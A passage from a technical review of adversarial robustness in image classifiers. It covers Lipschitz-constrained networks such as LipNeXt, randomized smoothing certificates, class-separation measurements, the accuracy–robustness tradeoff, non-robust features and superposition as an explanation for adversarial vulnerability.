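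The matrices must stay orthogonal during training, and an ordinary gradient step would not keep them so, so LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. The exact formula for the rotation is an infinite series, but a few terms are accurate enough when the steps are small. Once per pass through the data, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

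If the vector of class scores cannot change faster than 1 per unit of distance, the difference between any two scores cannot change faster than $\sqrt{2}$ per unit. A gap of 0.2 between the top two scores therefore guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within a radius of about 0.14. Multiplying the scores by ten would break the slope limit, so the network can widen the gap only by moving the boundary away from the image.

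The table below compares LipNeXt with two earlier networks of this kind. The Cayley network, from 2021, uses a matrix formula to make its layers orthogonal, and LiResNet, from 2023, penalises the estimated slope during training. All radii are measured in the L2 norm, and 36/255 is about 0.14.

| Pictures | Network | L2 radius | Unaltered pictures | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 36/255 | 74.6% | 61.4% |
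| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with generated pictures | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with generated pictures | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The "generated pictures" are extra training examples made by a diffusion model. Without them, enlarging the CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on unaltered pictures but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. On ImageNet, which has more data, larger networks did better on both measures. Much of the ImageNet gain comes from size, since LiResNet has 51 million parameters and the LipNeXt networks in these rows have two billion. At 36/255, BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network trained with generated pictures, is only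 half a point behind LipNeXt.

Randomized smoothing still certifies a larger share of images at the larger radii. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt in 2026. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 63% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 55.8% for LipNeXt at the smaller radius of 0.42. But LipNeXt's certificates are certain rather than highly probable, and computing them doesn't require thousands of noisy copies of each image.

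Some of these radii are small. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the changes DeepFool found for GoogLeNet had an average L2 length of about 0.37, more than twice the radius of 36/255.

### Weak guarantees against small changes to every pixel

Most of the attacks in the training experiments had an L-infinity limit, such as 8/255 for each pixel value, but the certificates here use L2. A change of $\varepsilon$ to each of $n$ pixel values has an L2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so an L2 radius of $R$ guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $R/\sqrt{n}$. Converting from L2 to L-infinity therefore divides the radius by about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for ImageNet.

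Salman and colleagues still obtained useful guarantees for very small changes, certifying 68.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 2/255 and 38.2% of ImageNet pictures at 1/255. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 attack limit of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and they certified about 25% of pictures at that radius, even with extra data. The best training methods in the earlier comparison kept a little over 50% accuracy under attack at this limit. Any single network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

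On ImageNet, a guarantee against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value requires an L2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, so the noise would hide almost all of the picture.

No conversion can avoid this if the proof uses only the vote shares under Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that such a proof covers exactly the changes within a ball of radius $R$ in L2. The L-infinity changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ form a cube, whose corners lie outside the ball when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $R/\sqrt{n}$. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* mentions extensions of smoothing to other norms, to which this argument does not apply.

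### Sufficient smoothness and the original cause

Both kinds of proof establish that a smooth enough classifier is robust within a stated radius, but not that ordinary classifiers fail because they are rough. A slope limit, like a slope penalty, restricts both steady slopes and ripples. By the earlier lower bound on steepness, a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot contain a wave of 10 cycles per unit with an amplitude above about 0.02. It also cannot contain a trend steeper than 1, so the gain in robustness could come from either restriction.

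Randomized smoothing looks like a better test of whether high-frequency components cause the flips, because averaging removes those components and preserves linear trends. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves every prediction unchanged and certifies the exact distance to the boundary. So if ordinary networks failed only because of linear trends, smoothing would not make them more robust.

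The published comparisons do not isolate the effect of averaging, because the smoothed and unsmoothed networks also differ in other ways. Cohen and colleagues compared their smoothed classifiers with an ordinary network of the same design, but they trained the base classifiers on noisy images and the ordinary network on clean ones. Training on noisy images can itself reduce the slope. Putting a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier causes the same problem, because it changes the function before any averaging.

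A cleaner experiment would measure the distance to one ordinary network's boundary with and without averaging, using noise strong enough to remove the suspected ripple. To shrink a wave to a tenth of its amplitude, $\sigma$ must be about 0.7 times the length of half a cycle. If GoogLeNet's boundary, at about 0.37, were due to a ripple with a half-cycle of that length, the experiment would need $\sigma \approx 0.25$, or 64 grey levels. A network trained only on clean pictures would misclassify many pictures with that much noise, so if averaging didn't increase the distance, the noise itself could be the reason. The experiment is more practical for faster ripples. Noise of 5 grey levels, which many networks tolerate, would remove most of any ripple with a half-cycle shorter than about 0.03.

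## Tests of whether the removed sensitivity was unnecessary

A smoothed or slope-limited classifier responds less to every change in its input, including changes that might help it tell the classes apart. According to the explanation under test, the task does not need the lost sensitivity. The main evidence is that images of different classes lie much farther apart than an attack can move them.

### How far apart the classes are

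*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports the L-infinity distance from each training picture to the nearest training picture of another class, and the same for each test picture. The smallest distances are:

| Pictures | Test to training | Training to training | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
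| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The SVHN figure leaves out three training pictures, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy.)

An attacker who can move every picture by $\varepsilon$ can make two pictures identical only if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. On CIFAR-10, $2\varepsilon$ is about 0.06, and the closest two pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart. A boundary halfway between them would be 0.106 from each, more than three times $\varepsilon$. SVHN has the smallest distance between classes. At the limit of $\varepsilon = 12/255$ in the curvature experiments, $2\varepsilon$ is 0.094, which equals that distance.

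As noted at the start, separation makes an accurate and robust classifier possible. To construct a smooth one for two classes, let $D_+(\mathbf{x})$ and $D_-(\mathbf{x})$ be the distances from a picture to the nearest possible member of each class, and let members of different classes be at least $2r$ apart. The score is

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{D_-(\mathbf{x}) - D_+(\mathbf{x})}{2r}.$$

For an image in the positive class, $D_+$ is zero and $D_-$ is at least $2r$, so the score is at least 1. Changing the image by a distance $d$ changes $D_+$ and $D_-$ by at most $d$ each, so the score changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. The score therefore cannot change sign within a distance $r$ of the image.

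This score requires the distance to every possible picture of a class, including pictures nobody has taken. A classifier that uses distances to the training pictures instead can misclassify pictures even when the classes are far apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes this case, where a picture is closer to an example of another class than to any example of its own.

L-infinity separation is also a weak requirement. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if a single pixel value differs by 54 grey levels, and almost any two photographs differ by that much somewhere.

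### Existing training methods do not find the smooth classifier

The same study trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their accuracy on training and test images. It attacked them using PGD with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 0.031. It measured slope as the largest ratio of output change to L-infinity input change within that limit, averaged over the test images.

| Training | Test accuracy | Under attack, training pictures | Under attack, test pictures | Average slope |
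|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

The robust networks were flexible enough to keep the correct label throughout the neighborhoods of more than 90% of their training images, but they did not match this for new images. A low slope did not guarantee robustness either. A network trained with a gradient penalty had an average slope of 28.5, close to that of an adversarially trained network, but only half its robust accuracy.

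Dropout narrowed the gap in accuracy between training and test pictures. With TRADES, it raised robust test accuracy to 52.3% and lowered the slope to 8.1. With adversarial training, it left robust accuracy about the same and raised the slope to 31.6. In both cases, test accuracy without an attack remained about nine points below the ordinary network's.

The researchers conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods rather than the task. A shortage of data may be part of the problem. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a two-dimensional example. Any line that separates the two classes is perfectly accurate, but only one is as far as possible from both. Learning that line requires examples near the facing edges of the classes, which a small sample may not contain. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*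 (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

So sensitivity that would be unnecessary with unlimited data may still be useful to a network that has only 50,000 pictures to learn from.

### A toy problem in which robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which more data would not help. Suppose each example has 3,072 features. The first is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with the wrong sign 5% of the time. Each of the others is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.05 times the label.

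One weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 3,071 has a standard deviation of only 0.018, and its sign gives the right label 99.7% of the time. An attack that shifts every feature by 0.1 can move the weak features' means from $+0.05$ to $-0.05$, or the reverse, which reduces the average's accuracy to 0.3%. The first feature keeps its sign under this attack, but a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time. Robustness to the attack therefore lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs by 4.7 percentage points.

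The conflict between accuracy and robustness applies to every classifier. After the attack, the weak features of a positive example have the same distribution as those of an unattacked negative example. Only the first feature still distinguishes the two, and each of its values is at most 19 times as likely for one as for the other (95% against 5%). A classifier that answers "positive" on 1% of unattacked negative examples can therefore answer "positive" on at most 19% of attacked positive examples. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

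The average of the weak features is a linear score, so the sensitivity that earns the extra accuracy involves no fast waves.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that this problem is unlike image classification. The problem's classes overlap because Gaussian noise can take any value, and the proof needs an attack at least twice as large as the means of the weak features. Attacks on real images are far smaller than the distance between classes.

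The toy data would pass the same separation test, which weakens this objection. Among 50,000 examples, the closest two from different classes would be about 3.8 apart in L-infinity, or 38 times the attack size, because random points in thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart. The study acknowledges that its theorem concerns all possible pictures, while its measurements cover only those in the datasets. The measured distances show that some function could label every picture in CIFAR-10 robustly, but not that anyone could learn such a function without seeing the test labels.

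### Perturbations that carry information about the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked in real pictures for features like the weak ones. They define a feature as any function from pictures to numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if the average of $y f(\mathbf{x})$ is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful.

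Their first experiment tried to remove such features from the training set:

1. They trained a network adversarially and recorded the output of its last internal layer for each training picture.
2. They took another training picture at random and altered it until that layer's output nearly matched the recorded one.
3. They gave the altered picture the label of the picture it was matched to, and trained a new network on the altered set in the ordinary way.

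Information that the robust network ignores should no longer predict the label, because it comes from a randomly chosen picture. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in the first step. The CIFAR-10 results, with attacks limited in L2, were:

| Training set | Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
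| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the modified data, with no penalty on slope and no adversarial attacks, produced a fairly robust network. Sensitivity to small input changes therefore depends partly on what the training images contain, not only on how networks fit them.

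The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. The L2 limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, or about two grey levels per pixel value, and 3 for the larger pictures of Restricted ImageNet. They then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. New networks trained on it nevertheless did well on the original, correctly labelled test pictures:

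| Choice of the wrong class | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second row is the stronger evidence. If every cat is labeled "deer", a network that learns from what people can see will call cats deer, and its test accuracy should fall to around zero. A network can reach 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations. With random wrong classes, a perturbation might also add a faint visible trace of the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small amount of accuracy.

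These results count against the claim that the lost sensitivity is always useless, but they don't show that it is indispensable. In the first table, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed pictures by 4.4 points and raised accuracy under the larger attack by 70.9 points. The robust network evidently used other information to classify most of the pictures.

Not all adversarial perturbations contain information that helps a network learn the classes. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and that no network could learn the classes from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. A ripple that training happened to leave in the learned function between training images would be a bug in this sense, and smoothing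 it away should not reduce accuracy.

### A small case of useful but fragile information

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem with two Gaussian classes, where training learns a mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\boldsymbol\Sigma$. The resulting score is linear, with weights $\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\mu$, so a direction in which the data vary little gets a large weight.

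Suppose the class means are $\pm 1$ with standard deviation 1 in one direction, and $\pm 0.1$ with standard deviation 0.05 in a second direction. A classifier that gives these directions weights of 1 and 40 is right 98.7% of the time. But a typical example is only 0.125 from the boundary, because the score depends mostly on the second direction.

Robust training replaces $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ with

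$$\boldsymbol\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\boldsymbol\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda \mathbf{I} + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\boldsymbol\Sigma + \tfrac14\boldsymbol\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. This treats every direction as if it varied more than it does, which matters most where the true variation is small. With $\lambda = 10$, the two weights become nearly equal at about 0.84 and 0.85. The typical distance to the boundary grows to 0.77, and accuracy falls to 86.4%. The tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin blamed largely on overfitting have the same shape, but here the tilt is the most accurate choice.

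### Why a network can learn from perturbations

A perturbation that looks like noise can teach a network about cats because the network that produced it had learned from cats. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, made this precise for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They build on an earlier theorem about training pictures that are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long enough training, the predicted class is the sign of

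$$\sum_n \lambda_n y_n\, \mathbf{x}_n\cdot\mathbf{z},$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the new picture, $\mathbf{x}_n$ and $y_n$ are the training pictures and labels, and the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive. The decision boundary is flat, so the best attack moves along $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n \mathbf{x}_n$. Every perturbation is therefore a faint weighted sum of the training pictures, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

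The score of a second network trained on the mislabelled pictures has two parts. The first comes from the pictures and their wrong labels, and the second comes from the perturbations, which always push the score toward the first network's answer. If the wrong labels are random, contributions to the first part mostly cancel. For a test picture that slightly resembles all $N$ training pictures, the second part is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, so the second network classifies the picture as the first does. Kumano and colleagues also prove a version of this result for perturbations added to pure noise, where the second network is trained without any natural pictures.

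The theorem requires the training pictures to be very nearly perpendicular to one another. If all $N$ pictures have the same length, the cosine of the angle between any two must be below $1/(3N)$. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/55$, which allows roughly 18 training pictures, and photographs are much more alike than random directions are. So the theorem explains how the transfer can happen, but it does not cover a network trained on CIFAR-10. Where it does apply, perturbations carry class information across a flat boundary without any high-frequency components in the learned function.

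### Too little sensitivity

A classifier can also be too insensitive, giving the same output after a change that should alter it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied this error in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using networks that can be run backwards from their internal values to a picture. They combined the class scores of one picture with the remaining internal values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second but had the class scores of the first.

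Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) connected the error to robust training in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made limited changes to MNIST digits that led people to read a different digit. Robust networks kept their original answers, which were now wrong. Some of these networks had certificates that correctly guaranteed their predictions would not change.

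The closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart in L-infinity distance, so the image halfway between them is 0.369 from each. No classifier can therefore keep both labels constant out to a distance of 0.4. Keeping labels constant can cause problems at smaller distances for digits outside the dataset, because a new stroke with a brightness of 0.3 or 0.4 is easy to see on a black background and stays within an L-infinity limit of that size.

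Training a network too strongly for smoothness can also reduce its accuracy, both with and without an attack. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubling the strength of the TRADES penalty on a small MNIST network reduced its average slope from 7.8 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.5% and accuracy under attack fell from 96.7% to 93.7%. A larger network also became smoother under the stronger penalty, but its accuracy stayed at 99.6% and its accuracy under attack rose from 98.5% to 98.7%.

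### Smooth fits may need many parameters

The difference between those two networks suggests that smoothness takes capacity. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a result of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise level allows for the true function, its Lipschitz constant $K$ must be at least of the order of

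$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A fit with a constant of order 1 therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, although about $n$ can be enough just to fit the labels.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that when inputs are scaled to length about 1, any function with Lipschitz constant $K$ stays within about $K/\sqrt d$ of its average on nearly all of them. Points drawn uniformly from a sphere or from a Gaussian have this property. A function with Lipschitz constant $K$ that is chosen without knowledge of the labels then has a probability of only about $e^{-c\,nd/K^2}$ of matching the noise in $n$ labels, for some constant $c$. A model with $p$ parameters of moderate size can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For one of them to match the noise, $p$ must be at least of the order of $nd/K^2$.

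For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 150 million, and for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels it is about 190 billion. A smaller $d$ would probably be more realistic, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Even with a better value of $d$, the unknown constants would make exact targets for model size meaningless.

The law also applies only to models that fit the noise, so it does not cover a network that leaves wrong labels unfitted, as adversarially trained networks partly do. Its bound is on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any photograph. Having enough parameters does not by itself make a network smooth. According to the law, a small network that memorises its training set must have some steepness that the task does not require.

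### Superposition

Another proposed explanation for sensitivity also involves limited capacity, but within the network's layers. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also affects the measured values of others.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three classes stored in two numbers. The directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. If the evidence for the classes is $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the score of class 2 minus that of class 1 is

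$$x_2 - x_1 - \sqrt2\, x_3.$$

The evidence for class 3 has the largest weight in this comparison, although it should not matter. Without superposition, the difference would be $x_2 - x_1$, and a score gap of 0.5 would put the boundary 0.35 from the input instead of 0.25.

Small linear networks were trained to identify the class with the most evidence after passing the evidence through a narrow layer. PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the stored directions, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples that left the true class unchanged. When the layer had two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

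More classes also make the task harder, but this explains only part of the drop. Five classes in five dimensions gave 92.0%, while six classes in two dimensions gave 31.0%. Since these networks are linear, superposition can bring the boundary closer without adding any high-frequency components.

Attacks also transfer better between networks that store features in similar ways. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their feature directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements.

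Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and vice versa. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Making each feature active less often led the networks to store more features and generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. However, vulnerability dipped when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, so the amount of superposition does not determine robustness by itself.

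Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a few features in a large dictionary, on ResNet-18s with different degrees of adversarial training. The more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They say they know of no other explanation, but a robust network may be easier to rebuild because it discards fragile information, as the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest, and so has less to store.

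In another test, adversarial images made with PGD activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features in the last stage as ordinary images did. This is consistent with the attack pushing many interfering features at once, but it does not show that the interference caused the flips.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. In the table below, overlap is the average absolute cosine between class directions, and match is the correlation between an attack's effects on the uninvolved classes and the effects predicted from the overlaps. Attacks had an L-infinity limit of 2/255.

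| Dimensions | Overlap | Match | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Superposition in this layer predicts the form of the attacks well when the layer is narrow, but it hardly affects how many succeed. Giving every class its own dimension cut the overlap by 80% but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by more than 30 points. Of the pictures that each network originally classified correctly, the network with two dimensions still classified about 20% correctly under attack, and the one with ten about 15%. Interference in earlier layers might explain the remaining vulnerability, but this experiment did not control it.

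Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial vulnerability, but that they have not shown it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks, because nobody can yet adjust it there directly. If it does contribute, the sensitivity it causes is useless for the task, but removing superposition would still reduce accuracy whenever the network needs the extra features that superposition lets it store.
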